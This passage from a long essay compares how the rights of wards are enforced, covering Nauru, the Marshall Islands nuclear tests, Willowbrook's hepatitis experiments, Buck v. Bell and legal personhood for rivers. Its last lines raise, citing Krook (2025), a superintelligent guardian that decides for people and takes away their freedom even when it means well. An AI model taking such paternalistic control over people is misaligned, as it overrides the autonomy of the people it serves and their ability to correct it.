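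Australia settled before the Court could decide whether it had broken its duties. In PacLII's *Agreement between Australia and the Republic of Nauru* (1993), it promised A$107 million to help Nauru prepare for its "post-phosphate future", wording that presents the money as aid. The Independent reported that Australia had departed from Britain and New Zealand's position by making the offer, although both later contributed. Down To Earth's *From riches to rags* reported that Nauru's president called the settlement generous, but the article expressed doubt that it would do much for the islanders' prospects.

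Nauru came closer than any other trust territory to getting the accounting that Blackstone thought a guardian owed a ward who came of age. But it had to become independent first, and by then the trustees had mined about a third of the island. Nauru kept mining, and its governments later lost much of the proceeds through bad investments. That does not excuse the trustees, who owed the Nauruans a duty that a government spending its own country's money does not.

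### Nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands

The United States held the Marshall Islands as part of a Pacific territory designated a "strategic area". The United Nations Charter gave supervision of such areas to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The Charter also listed international peace and security first among the aims of trusteeship, before the advancement of the inhabitants.

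The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, all but two of them after it became their trustee. On 1 March 1954 its largest test, Castle Bravo, dropped radioactive ash on Rongelap and Utirik. American ships evacuated the islanders only after two to three days. Many suffered burns and hair loss, and some later developed thyroid tumours.

That April, Marshallese leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests at once. If the United States considered the tests absolutely necessary, the leaders asked for better precautions and payment for the land it had taken. Under the new rules, the petition went directly to the supervisor, the Trusteeship Council. The Council sympathised and urged the United States, as trustee, to take precautions and compensate the islanders, but it did not call for an end to the tests, which continued for four more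 years.

The Marshall Islands became self-governing in 1986 under a Compact of Free Association, which gave the United States control of their defence. In a linked agreement, the United States provided $150 million to settle all claims from its nuclear tests. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal then awarded more than $2 billion, far beyond what the fund could pay. The people of Bikini won $563 million but received less than 1% of it. American courts dismissed the islanders' lawsuits, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear their appeals in 2010. The United States maintains that it has settled the claims.

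Nauru had no such settlement to overcome, and Australia had accepted the International Court's jurisdiction in advance, whereas the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance in 1986. The Marshallese agreed to give up their claims while the United States was still their trustee and before anyone had fully measured the damage. A probate judge would closely scrutinize a ward's release of her guardian from liability if it was part of the deal that ended the guardianship.

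### What brought the exits about

Trusteeship's declared aim of self-government or independence mattered most when the United Nations set a deadline. It gave Italy ten years to administer Somaliland, and the territory became independent on schedule in 1960. But French Togoland and the French Cameroons became independent in the same year as most of France's other African colonies, which were not under trusteeship. This suggests that the declared aim may have helped territories gain independence but was evidently not essential.

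In Tanganyika, local politics and outside oversight reinforced each other. In 1954, a UN visiting mission suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected, but the oversight gave Julius Nyerere, the leader of the main nationalist party, a platform, and he went to New York the next year to put his case to the Trusteeship Council. His party's support made Britain's position hard to maintain. The party won elections, and Tanganyika became independent in 1961.

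A guardian may also end a guardianship because it no longer needs it. According to the Toynbee Prize Foundation, Britain found answering to the League about Iraq so burdensome that it preferred to declare the country fit for statehood in 1932, while keeping military and economic dominance there. The Mandates Commission had worried about Iraq's minorities, and within a year Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian Christians. Unlike the termination of American tribes, Britain's exit gave the ward a recognised government, but it also ended outside protection for the people that government threatened.

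Historians disagree about how much credit the oversight deserves. In a review of Pedersen's book, Gallagher (2015) describes the League body as "chipping away at imperial rule". The legal scholar Antony Anghie argues that Western powers learned from the mandates how to keep economic control over formally sovereign countries. Pedersen partly agrees, since she also describes statesmen turning to client states and economic concessions. Adom Getachew, in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), gives most of the credit to anticolonial leaders who turned self-determination into a right.

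The timing supports Getachew's account. In December 1960, with many newly independent members voting, the General Assembly declared that inadequate preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This rejected Article 22's assumption that a people must prove itself ready before it can govern itself. Both colonies and trust territories could use the declaration, and within two years only three trust territories remained.

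Palau was the last territory to leave trusteeship, and its own constitution delayed its exit. The constitution banned nuclear weapons unless 75% of voters agreed to allow them, but the United States wanted a compact that would let its nuclear-armed ships visit. Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time a majority supported it, but less than 75%. In 1992 they changed the constitution so that a simple majority would be enough, and a year later 68% voted in favour. Palau became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

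## Willowbrook and the failure of custodial institutions

The League of Nations and the United Nations at least made guardians answer questions from other governments. New York State answered to hardly anyone for Willowbrook State School, its institution on Staten Island for children and adults with intellectual disabilities. The state owned the buildings, employed the staff and set the budget. By 1973, more than half the residents had lived there for over twenty years.

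### Six thousand residents

*The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited* (Krugman, 1986) puts Willowbrook's planned capacity at 3,000, while the American Civil Liberties Union puts it at about 4,000. The population passed 4,000 in 1955 and reached 6,200 in 1969. The director told state legislators that beds in many dormitories were so close together that staff practically had to climb over them to reach the children.

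After residents and their families sued, federal judge Orrin Judd held five days of hearings and visited the school. *New York St. Ass'n for Retard. Child., Inc. v. Rockefeller* (1973), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, sets out his findings. The population had fallen to 4,727, but Willowbrook still had only half the doctors it needed. Professional standards called for one attendant for every five severely disabled residents during the first shift, yet a single attendant in a dayroom often had fifteen or more. At least one toilet in every group didn't work. In eight months of 1972, there were more than 1,300 reports of injuries, assaults and fights. Parents testified that their children had lost an eye, teeth and part of an ear, which another resident had bitten off.

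Budget cuts had made this worse. From December 1970 the state stopped replacing staff who left, and the freeze lasted almost a year.

### The hepatitis unit

Hepatitis spread easily in Willowbrook's crowded wards, where most residents were not toilet trained. Between 1956 and 1972, researchers from New York University deliberately infected some newly admitted children with the disease. Saul Krugman, a paediatrician, led the work from 1958. In one series of experiments, the researchers injected children with gamma globulin, which contains protective antibodies, and then fed some of them virus taken from other patients' faeces. They hoped a mild infection would leave lasting immunity. More than 700 children took part in the studies, though the researchers infected only some of them.

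Education Development Center's *Willowbrook Hepatitis Experiments* (2009) reprints a letter that the researchers sent to parents in November 1958. The letter mentioned that "virus is introduced", but it offered the procedure as a "new form of prevention" and named no risks. A parent could easily have taken the procedure for a vaccine. The researchers reported in *Evidence for Two Distinctive Clinical Epidemiological and Immunological Types of Infection* (1967) that parents consented after learning of the potential risks. Staff may have explained the risks in person, since some parents had interviews. The researchers later held group meetings and tours, and gave families about two weeks to decide.

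In 1964 overcrowding closed Willowbrook's main school to new admissions, but parents heard that the hepatitis unit still had places. A mother who could no longer cope at home might understand the experiment perfectly and still feel that she had to agree. Better information could not make that choice free. Krugman excluded orphans and wards of the state, so every child in the study had a parent who could refuse, but those parents badly needed a place for their child from the institution asking for their consent.

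*The Willowbrook Letters* (Goldby, Krugman and colleagues, 1971) is a debate in the medical journal The Lancet about the experiments. Stephen Goldby opened it by arguing that a doctor who finds conditions like those at Willowbrook should improve them instead of using them for research. Krugman replied that new children would catch hepatitis within six to twelve months anyway, that it was mild at their age, and that his unit protected them from the school's other infections.

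Krugman's claim that infection was inevitable has not held up well. According to The New York Review of Books, two researchers later used his own published data to estimate the risk of infection outside the study at 30% to 53%. Krugman cited blood tests from the 1970s in which more than 90% of residents showed signs of past infection, but many of them had lived at Willowbrook for decades. His special unit protected children only temporarily, because they moved to ordinary wards after their part in the research ended.

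Krugman also infected some children with hepatitis B, which can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer years later. Carl Elliott, the New York Review's critic, says hepatitis B was not endemic at Willowbrook, but Krugman reported that stored blood samples showed it had been there since 1956. Even if he was right, those tests came in the 1970s, so they cannot have been his reason for infecting children in the mid-1960s. Nobody followed the children's health after the studies, so nobody knows how many later fell seriously ill.

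The theologian Paul Ramsey, whose essay appears alongside work by Goldby and colleagues, noted that nearly 1,000 adults worked at Willowbrook and were exposed to the same virus. They could have consented for themselves, but the published reports mention no attempt to recruit them. He also asked why the state had not housed new arrivals elsewhere while it cleaned up one building at a time. The university's medical faculty, two state departments and a military research board had all approved the experiments, but none of them had the job of representing the children.

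### Why nobody stopped it

State officials knew about the conditions. Legislative reports had described overcrowding and too few staff since 1964. Senator Robert Kennedy visited Willowbrook in 1965 and said it bordered on "a snake pit". According to the College of Staten Island, which now occupies the site, officials ignored advocates, and the school fired employees who raised concerns.

The state had a financial reason to keep admitting people. *Willowbrook State School*, a history in a student journal, explains that state funding rose with the number of residents, regardless of the care they received. The federal government reimbursed about half of Willowbrook's budget and rated it as an intermediate care institution. Withdrawing that rating would probably have taken money from residents who had nowhere else to live.

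Willowbrook's director once wrote to about 5,000 parents offering to discuss taking their children home. Only 24 responded, and two children left. Families could find almost no therapy or schooling outside institutions, and doctors often told them an institution was the best place for a disabled child.

In Goode (2005), *Bill Bronston and Friends*, Diana McCourt, whose daughter lived at Willowbrook, says many parents were grateful to have a place at all. They spent their energy on emergencies, such as a broken heating plant or a building with no clothes for its residents, and tried to stay friendly with administrators who might grant small favours. People from the main parents' association came to meetings and told the more radical parents to keep quiet, because the association had friends in the state government. McCourt once brought her own mother, who could not bear to look at the residents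 and kept saying the curtains were pretty.

Residents also had little legal recourse. The ACLU's *Cleaning Up the Snake Pit* reports that parents or guardians had usually agreed to an admission, so it counted as voluntary, and lawyers widely assumed that this left no basis for a complaint about conditions. A parent's consent could thus weaken the child's claim against the institution. However, Judge Judd found that only 27% of residents were there on voluntary application, and that they had no more chance of leaving than the rest.

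In late 1971 Jane Kurtin of the *Staten Island Advance* published a month of articles about Willowbrook. Two of the school's doctors, Michael Wilkins and William Bronston, had been helping parents to organise. The school fired Wilkins in January 1972, and he took the television reporter Geraldo Rivera and a camera crew into the wards. Viewers saw naked children lying on the floor in their own waste, in rooms with hardly any staff.

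Kennedy's visit had also drawn attention but changed little. This time, organised parents and civil liberties lawyers used the publicity to start a lawsuit in March 1972, and officials had to keep answering questions long after press attention faded.

### The total institution

A decade earlier, the sociologist Erving Goffman had described how such places work. He spent a year in the mid-1950s observing St. Elizabeths, a large federal psychiatric hospital in Washington, while working as an assistant to its athletic director. In *Asylums* (1961) he called it a "total institution", where people sleep, work and spend their free time in one place, under one authority, in large groups that follow the same timetable.

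For most people, different authorities control different parts of life. A woman whose boss mistreats her can go home, tell her family and see a doctor who does not work for him. In a total institution, the people who supervise, house and treat a resident are colleagues. If she complains about an attendant, the complaint goes to his supervisor, who may know her mainly through notes the attendant wrote. She cannot threaten to leave, and outsiders rarely see enough to complain on her behalf.

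Goffman also described "looping", in which staff treat a resident's reaction to the institution as a further reason to control him. Suppose a man breaks a chair because attendants have locked him in a room all day. They record that he is violent and lock him up for longer. Neglect can also produce evidence against a resident. Bernard Carabello had cerebral palsy but was misdiagnosed with an intellectual disability, and he entered Willowbrook at three. In his eighteen years there, he received only five years of education and therapy. Staff who saw residents sitting idle could conclude that they were incapable of anything else.

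Critics have questioned how typical Goffman's patients were. In 1979 the sociologist Raymond Weinstein reviewed surveys of psychiatric patients and found that most viewed their hospitals favourably. Patients may hesitate to criticise people who decide when they can go home, but this is unlikely to explain every favourable answer. Goffman admitted that he saw the hospital from a middle-class man's point of view and gathered no statistics. A total institution can evidently be decent if it has enough good staff, but its residents have very little power to correct it if it gets worse.

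### A plant and a film night

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested what happens when residents get back a little control. Their 1976 experiment involved 91 people on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The administrator told residents of one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, could arrange their rooms and should say what they wanted changed. They could choose a plant to look after and pick one of two nights to see a film. He told residents of the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. Nurses gave them plants and did the watering, and the staff decided which night they would see the film.

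Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved overall, compared with 21% of the second, according to ratings by the residents and by nurses who did not know the purpose of the experiment. Rodin and Langer followed up after eighteen months and reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

The researchers soon corrected the mortality result. A calculation error had made the difference look clearly significant, when chance could produce one that large nearly one time in ten. They had also assigned people by floor rather than individually, so other differences between the floors, such as their nurses, could explain part of the result.

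Related experiments gave mixed results. In 1976 Richard Schulz found that residents of a retirement home did better when they could choose or predict the times of visits from students. But when he and Barbara Hanusa followed up after the visits ended, those residents had declined. Giving someone control and then taking it away may do harm. There is reasonable evidence that choice improves residents' mood and activity, but little evidence that choices about a plant and a film night lengthen their lives. The ordinary case for letting residents make such choices does not depend on their living longer.

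### What judges ordered

The lawyers who sued over Willowbrook had an encouraging precedent in *Wyatt v. Stickney*. Judge Frank Johnson ruled in that case in 1971 that Alabama owed treatment to the people it had confined in a psychiatric hospital. He extended the case to Partlow, a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, and in 1972 set 49 detailed standards for such places. Bruce Ennis, one of the lawyers who had worked on Partlow, then sued over Willowbrook, a much larger institution in his own city.

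In 1973 Judge Judd refused to close Willowbrook or order everything the residents asked for, but he held that all residents, including those whose parents had admitted them voluntarily, had a constitutional right to protection from harm. He ordered the state to improve safety while the case continued.

The two sides settled in 1975. Judd (1975), in *New York State Ass'n for Retard. Ch., Inc. v. Carey*, approved 29 pages of standards and a panel to monitor compliance. He now accepted that an institution can harm people by letting them lose skills or preventing them from developing any. New York had to move most residents to homes in the community and reduce Willowbrook to no more than 250 beds within six years. The state missed the deadline, according to the National Council on Disability's *Forty Years After the Willowbrook Consent Decree* (2015), and Willowbrook did not close until September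 1987.

Other judges went further, but the Supreme Court limited their rulings. In 1977 Judge Raymond Broderick ruled that Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution, violated its residents' rights by segregating them, and ordered the state to move them out. An appeal court relied instead on a "bill of rights" that Congress had passed for people with developmental disabilities in 1975. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that this gave residents no enforceable rights, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition of federal funding to the states. In 1984 the Court ruled that a federal court could not order state officials to obey their own state's law. The parties settled that year, and Pennhurst closed in 1987.

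Between those decisions, the Court heard the case of Nicholas Romeo, a Pennhurst resident with the mental ability of a toddler. He had suffered at least 63 injuries in about two and a half years, and his mother sued on his behalf. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the justices held that the state owed him reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and enough training to secure both. But courts had to presume that a qualified professional's decision was valid unless it departed substantially from accepted standards. A professional who could not meet those standards because of budget constraints would not have to pay damages.

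Judges know less than clinicians about treating someone like Romeo, but experts also approved the hepatitis studies, and professionals who work for an institution may come to accept what it can afford. The exception for budgets is fair to an overworked doctor, but it means that a resident may get no compensation for an injury caused by the legislature's decision not to hire more staff.

### Advocates with a right of entry

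The 1975 act's bill of rights was unenforceable, but the act also required every state that wanted its federal disability grants to set up a protection and advocacy agency, independent of the bodies that provide care. These agencies have the legal right to investigate suspected abuse, enter institutions, speak to residents in private, obtain records and sue. Willowbrook's residents had no such advocates and had to hope that a sympathetic doctor would risk his job. In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia's agency to sue state officials in federal court for records about deaths and injuries in state institutions, even though the agency was itself part of the state.

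Congress gave the 57 agencies about $45 million for their work on developmental disabilities in the 2025 fiscal year. They also receive other grants, some of which the Trump administration proposed to cut in its 2026 budget. They have too little money to regularly visit every place where disabled people live, and they may have to sue governments, including the federal government that funds them.

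In England, abuse recurred despite inspections, and undercover filming twice revealed what official visits had missed. In 2011 a BBC programme filmed staff assaulting patients at Winterbourne View, a private hospital for people with learning disabilities. The government promised to move people who did not need to be in such hospitals into the community by June 2014, but many remained. In 2019 the BBC filmed staff mocking and threatening patients at another private hospital, Whorlton Hall, which the Care Quality Commission had rated "good". An independent review in 2020 found that the commission had been wrong not to publish a critical draft report from 2015. A second review, by the psychologist Glynis Murphy, recommended more unannounced visits, including in the evenings and at weekends.

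### After the move

New York had gained from overcrowding at Willowbrook. As its remaining institutions shrank, federal payments gave the state a new reason to keep them open, because it could profit from them even when they were nearly empty. The House Oversight Committee (2012) cited a federal finding that Medicaid was paying $1.5 million a year for each resident. A newspaper investigation described in IRE's *Institutionalized individuals are "cash cows" for the state of New York* concluded that the state had broken its promise to close the institutions by 2000 because closing them would cost it about a billion dollars a year.

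Most people who left institutions seem to have benefited. James Conroy and Valerie Bradley followed more than 1,100 Pennhurst residents and reported in 1985 that those who moved to small homes became better at everyday tasks, while similar people who stayed changed little. Many families who had opposed the move supported it afterwards. Later American studies also generally found gains in daily living skills, though the effect on difficult behaviour was less consistent.

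Health is a more serious concern. In 1996 David Strauss and Theodore Kastner estimated that, after adjusting for differences in disability, the risk of death in California was 72% higher in the community than in institutions. Conroy and a colleague found no such increase among people who had left Pennhurst. The findings may differ because some places arranged medical care for former residents better than others. A large institution has doctors on site, while a small home depends on its staff to notice when a resident who cannot speak is ill and take him to a doctor.

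Small homes can also hide neglect, because inspectors have many more places to visit. Willowbrook's former residents have a protection against this that other disabled people lack, a permanent court order from 1993. It guarantees their services and their right to complain, and lawyers will monitor it until the last former resident dies, according to the NYCLU, the New York branch of the ACLU.

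## Who enforces a ward's rights: the cases compared

Few other wards have had anything like the lifelong monitoring that protects Willowbrook's former residents. The table compares all nine legal cases on four points: the standard by which others decide for the ward, who can enforce it, which choices the ward keeps, and how the status ends.

| Wards | Standard of decision | Who can enforce it | Choices kept | Way out |
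|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown wards and children in state custody | The Crown's profit, later the child's welfare as officials saw it | The court that sold the wardship; since *Gault*, the child's lawyer | Very few | Coming of age, or earlier release |
| American adults under guardianship | Best interests, sometimes what the ward would have chosen | Probate courts, relying on the guardian's reports | Whatever the order leaves, often nothing | Usually death, rarely restoration |
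| Adults without capacity in England and Ireland | Best interests in England, the person's will and preferences in Ireland | Courts and, in England, council assessors | Every decision they can make | Regaining capacity; in Ireland, a review of every ward |
| Patients who cannot decide | Substituted judgment or best interests | Relatives or doctors who go to court | Instructions given in advance | Recovery or death |
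| Children with parents | Best interests | Courts and welfare agencies | More with age, but judges can override a refusal | Eighteenth birthday |
| Animals | No unnecessary suffering | Inspectors, prosecutors and charities | None in law | None |
| American Indian nations | Congress's judgment, limited by treaties and statutes | The tribes, where Congress lets them sue | Self-government, subject to Congress | Termination, or running services while keeping the trust |
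| Mandates and trust territories | The people's well-being and development | League and UN bodies, mainly through publicity | Petitions and, in places, local government | Independence or joining another state |
| Residents of institutions | Professional judgment | Families and lawyers in court, later advocacy agencies | Very few | A move to the community, often under a court order |

Most of these standards sound kind, but they made a difference to wards mainly when someone other than the guardian could argue about them before a judge, as David James's family did.

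The enforcers differed much more, and several had ties to the guardian. The Court of Wards heard complaints against the people it had sold the wards to. Tribes once needed the Interior Department's approval to hire a lawyer to sue the government. Most other wards depended on someone else who was willing to sue, could afford to, and could persuade a court to hear the case.

### Who may act for someone else

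American courts limit who may bring a case on another person's behalf as a "next friend." The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Simmons, who had been sentenced to death for multiple murders, had given up his right to appeal and did not want a next friend. Another prisoner, Jonas Whitmore, tried to appeal for him anyway.

The justices took two conditions from earlier cases. A next friend must explain why the person cannot appear for himself, for instance because he is mentally incompetent or out of reach, like a prisoner held in Korea whose sister had acted for him. The next friend must also be "truly dedicated to the best interests" of that person. Some judges had suggested that a next friend also needs a significant relationship with the person, and one court had turned away a prisoner's minister and first cousin. The next friend has to prove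 that he qualifies, because the courts want to keep out "intruders or uninvited meddlers".

Whitmore did not meet the first condition, because the Arkansas courts had found that Simmons understood his choice. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the Constitution requires an appeal in every capital case, whatever the prisoner wants. He may have been right, but that would be a reason for the state to provide the appeal automatically. Letting Whitmore overrule Simmons would have given Whitmore a guardian's power over a man competent to decide for himself.

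These conditions can be a problem when the ward needs to sue the guardian. In *Sam M. Ex Rel. Elliott v. Carcieri*, outsiders sued Rhode Island over its treatment of foster children. The state argued that the outsiders had not shown enough dedication to the children, and that the children already had guardians ad litem. But the family court had appointed those guardians only for its own proceedings. A federal appeals court let the outsiders continue. Requiring a close relationship would have made it hardest for the children with the fewest friends to get a hearing.

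### Carrie Buck's guardian and lawyer

Carrie Buck had the safeguards that Gerald Gault lacked, including a lawyer and an appeal. In 1924 Virginia allowed its institutions to sterilise inmates they judged likely to pass on insanity, epilepsy or "feeblemindedness". Albert Priddy, the superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, wanted a court to approve the law before he relied on it. He chose Buck, who was eighteen, for the test case.

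The law required notice, a guardian and a hearing in the inmate's presence, and it gave the inmate a right to go to court. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, used private letters and the Colony board's minutes to show how little these safeguards protected Buck. Her guardian, Robert Shelton, received a fee for each case. For at least ten years he was the only guardian inmates had at these hearings, sometimes representing as many as 25 at once. He did appeal against the order to sterilise Buck, but Priddy had asked him to, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)*.

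Shelton hired Irving Whitehead as Buck's lawyer. Whitehead had sat on the Colony's first board, where he approved Priddy's earlier requests to sterilise inmates. He was also a boyhood friend of Aubrey Strode, who had written the law and now represented the Colony. One of the Colony's buildings was named after Whitehead, and the state's institutions paid him more than $1,000 in fees.

At the trial, Strode called local witnesses, doctors and a eugenicist, while Whitehead called nobody. Buck's school records would have shown that she had reached the sixth grade and that a teacher had praised her behaviour and schoolwork. Priddy described her as immoral because she had a child outside marriage. Buck later said that her foster mother's nephew had raped her, and her foster parents had sent her to the Colony because of the pregnancy.

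Buck lost in Virginia's highest court in November 1925. The next month Whitehead and Strode went together to the Colony's board and advised that the case was "in admirable shape" for the U.S. Supreme Court. In 1927 the justices upheld the law eight to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Whitehead questioned the science behind the law only after that ruling, in a petition for a rehearing. The Colony sterilised Buck that October. Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 inmates between 1927 and 1972.

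Lombardo concludes that Whitehead "failed because he intended to fail". That seems the best explanation, because Whitehead told his client's opponents that her case was going well for them.

A few years earlier, a father with little money or schooling had given Priddy more trouble. Priddy had sterilised George Mallory's wife and one of his daughters and was holding another daughter, Nannie. In 1917 Mallory wrote to Priddy demanding her return and told him, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are". Priddy threatened to have him arrested. The family had found lawyers, who got Nannie out before anyone could operate on her. A jury rejected a claim for damages, but the judge reportedly warned Priddy to stop sterilising patients until the law changed. Another superintendent recalled that the lawsuit had frightened all of them. Priddy wanted the 1924 law, and then the test case, largely to protect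 himself from another such lawsuit.

### What an enforcer needs

An enforcer must first be independent of the guardian. Carrie Buck's lawyer, Whitehead, was experienced, paid and familiar with the Colony, but he used these advantages to help the other side. Buck would probably have done better with a new lawyer who had no ties to the Colony.

An independent enforcer is of little use without information. Minnesota's courts are independent of guardians but learn about most wards from the guardians' own reports. People living in the League of Nations mandates had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. The American protection and advocacy agencies are better placed because they can go into facilities and look for themselves.

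An enforcer also needs money that the guardian does not control, even if the enforcer is a relative who cares about the ward. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, told a woman who wanted to act for her mother that she could not proceed in federal court without a lawyer. Britney Spears had plenty of money, but her conservators decided how to spend it.

Someone must also be able to compel the guardian to change. The Permanent Mandates Commission could only criticise the attack on the Bondelswarts. The court in the Willowbrook case could issue orders, but the state still missed its deadline.

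Finally, an enforcer should be loyal to what the ward wants, as far as anyone can discover it. *Whitmore* requires only dedication to the ward's best interests, which many guardians would also claim. A lawyer who argues for what he thinks is good for his client may agree with the guardian, and then nobody presents the ward's own view. Asked at her hearing whether she had anything to say, Carrie Buck answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." A loyal lawyer would have made sure she understood what the Colony planned to do, and then asked her again in private.

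These requirements can conflict. The people who know a ward best are seldom independent, as was the case with Happy's keepers and with the Willowbrook parents who feared losing their child's place. Independent people often know much less about her. Since one person will rarely meet all the requirements, a ward is safer with several possible enforcers who do not answer to one another.

### Speaking for a river

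Loyalty to the ward's wishes is impossible if the ward has none. The American law professor Christopher Stone nevertheless proposed guardians for forests, oceans and rivers. Stone (1972), in *Should Trees Have Standing?*, argued that a thing holds legal rights only if some public body will review what others do to it and three further conditions are met:

- it can start legal action
- a court must take its own injury into account
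- any remedy must benefit it

A river failed all three tests under the common law. Stone imagined a polluter who does $10,000 of damage to a stream each year, while the pollution costs the landowners who sue only $3,000. If stopping would cost more than $3,000, the polluter can compensate them and keep polluting, and none of the money has to go towards cleaning the stream. The landowners could also win a court order against the pollution and then accept payment not to enforce it.

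He wanted a court to appoint a guardian, perhaps an environmental group, with rights to inspect the river, sue in its name and speak at official hearings. When critics said the Interior Department already looked after public land, he replied that people need independent counsel even when the government is acting for their benefit. He compared environmentalists' relations with the department to the "uneasy peace" between Indians and the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

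Others doubted that a guardian could know what a river needs. Stone answered that he could tell when his lawn needed water from the yellowing and the dry soil. His answer is convincing for poison in a stream but less so for a dam, which may help some species and harm others. He also admitted that overseeing the guardian would be especially difficult with no human beneficiary to keep watch, and suggested assigning that oversight to the attorney general.

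The U.S. Supreme Court did not adopt his idea. According to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, the Court refused the Sierra Club standing to challenge a development in California's Mineral King Valley, but Justice William Douglas cited Stone in a dissent arguing that the valley itself should be able to sue.

New Zealand came much closer to Stone's proposal when it settled a dispute with the Māori tribes, or iwi, of the Whanganui River. The iwi had sought recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s, the NZ Herald reported. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* makes the river a legal person called Te Awa Tupua. Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, which acts in the river's name. The iwi and a government minister each nominate one, and they must agree on both appointments. The first pair were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira, and the Whanganui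 Chronicle (2017) described their role as representing neither side.

Neither the government nor the iwi can fill the office alone, which is a sensible way to make it independent. The guardians have advisers and administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health. But their power to compel is limited. Officials making certain decisions about the river must recognise and provide for its status and values, or at least have particular regard to them, and explain in writing how they did so, but they keep their discretion. The Act also leaves existing private property rights and rights to the water unchanged, so although the river is a legal person, it does not own its water. Genesis Energy, whose hydroelectric scheme diverts some of the headwaters, has a seat on the group that plans for the river's health.

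There is little evidence yet of what the Act has achieved. Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student at Yale, spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, including tribal leaders, farmers and officials. Te Ao Māori News' *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (2026) reports his preliminary finding that the Act's main effect so far is a slow cultural shift, as officials and farmers rethink their obligations to the river. This shift could eventually matter more than a lawsuit, but it is hard to measure, and interviews cannot show whether the water is cleaner.

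Simon (2026) argues in *The limits of legal personhood* that the arrangement will remain a "bicultural compromise" unless it lets Māori exercise real authority over their ancestral lands and waters. A recent case gives this view some support. Husband (2026) reports in *River Iwi Win Landmark Battle for Awa Protection* that iwi won stronger protection for the Waikato and Waipā rivers in the Environment Court. Those rivers are not legal persons, but iwi have their own stake in them and are prepared to go to court to protect them.

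The Whanganui's protection also depends on other laws that Parliament can change. By July 2026 the government was replacing the Resource Management Act, one of the main laws through which the river's status takes effect. The government promised that obligations in Treaty settlement laws would carry over to the new councils, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Deals with iwi get tick from Taranaki council* (2026).

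### Speaking for people not yet born

Future generations cannot say what they want either, though they will eventually have opinions about how people treated them. Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for them in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to the post in 2008. He could investigate complaints, obtain documents, ask for a halt to official decisions that threatened serious environmental damage, and join court cases. Few enforcers in the table had as much independence from ministers or as many ways to intervene.

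But he had no protection from parliament. A new government with a two-thirds majority rewrote the constitution and abolished his separate office in January 2012, more than two years before his term was due to end. A deputy to the general human rights ombudsman took over the work, but must ask the ombudsman to use the most important legal powers.

The same reorganisation cut short the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled this unlawful, because EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. No EU law required a commissioner for future generations, so Fülöp's office had no comparable defence.

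Israel's parliament had appointed a similar commissioner in 2001, with the power to ask for time to examine bills, and let the post lapse when his term ended in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, whose recommendations public bodies must follow or give reasons for rejecting. Three offices are too few to establish a rule, but politicians may find it easier to tolerate an enforcer who cannot delay them, and unborn people cannot vote to keep one whom politicians find troublesome.

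### Late voices, whole peoples and partial exits

Wards who later become able to speak for themselves can correct both the guardian and the enforcer. Nauru sued Australia after independence, and Carrie Buck lived to tell Lombardo what had happened to her. Neither could undo the damage, but people know much more about it because they spoke. A river cannot complain, so its guardians could misjudge its needs for decades.

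Peoples have some advantages over individual wards. They can outlast a bad guardian, share the cost of lawyers and choose leaders to speak for them. The Navajos have been trying to establish their rights to the Colorado River since 1961, whereas an elderly woman may die before a court hears her petition. But leaders or a small minority can give away what belongs to everyone. For example, few of the Menominee had voted when the tribe first accepted termination.

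A guardian can give up control without giving up every duty. The 1975 law on tribal self-determination let tribes take over their services and keep the federal trust relationship, and Willowbrook's court order still covered residents after they left the institution. The Menominee and Iraq's Assyrians, however, lost outside protection while they still needed it.

### Conscience and outside pressure

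Lawsuits, audits and newspaper investigations mostly record failures. Millions of parents and relatives treat their wards well and are never investigated, so the nine cases cannot show how often a guardian's conscience is enough to protect a ward.

Where guardians failed, reform usually required outsiders with power of their own. Landowners in Parliament ended the Court of Wards, and war and sanctions helped push South Africa out of Namibia. People acting on conscience often started the process, as the doctors who spoke up at Willowbrook did, but changing that institution took television coverage and a federal court.

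There are counterexamples. European voters and politicians improved housing for hens, which could not pressure anyone. Ireland decided to review the cases of all its adult wards. Few of them could have campaigned for this, but the UN convention gave the government a reason to act. As head of the Bureau of Indian Affairs, John Collier helped persuade Congress to end allotment in 1934. He had spent much of the previous decade attacking the bureau from outside, so the government had put one of the bureau's critics in charge of it.

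Conscience can also make things worse. The founders of the juvenile courts sincerely wanted to help children, and they removed the procedures that Gerald Gault later needed. They had no selfish motive for an opponent to expose. They were also sure they knew what was good for a child, which probably made it harder to see that a child might need a lawyer to argue against them.

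## Safeguards and exit when the guardian is superintelligent

A superintelligent guardian might mean as well as the founders of the juvenile courts did and also know what was best for its wards. Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people would lose their freedom even under such a guardian.

### Why deciding better is not enough

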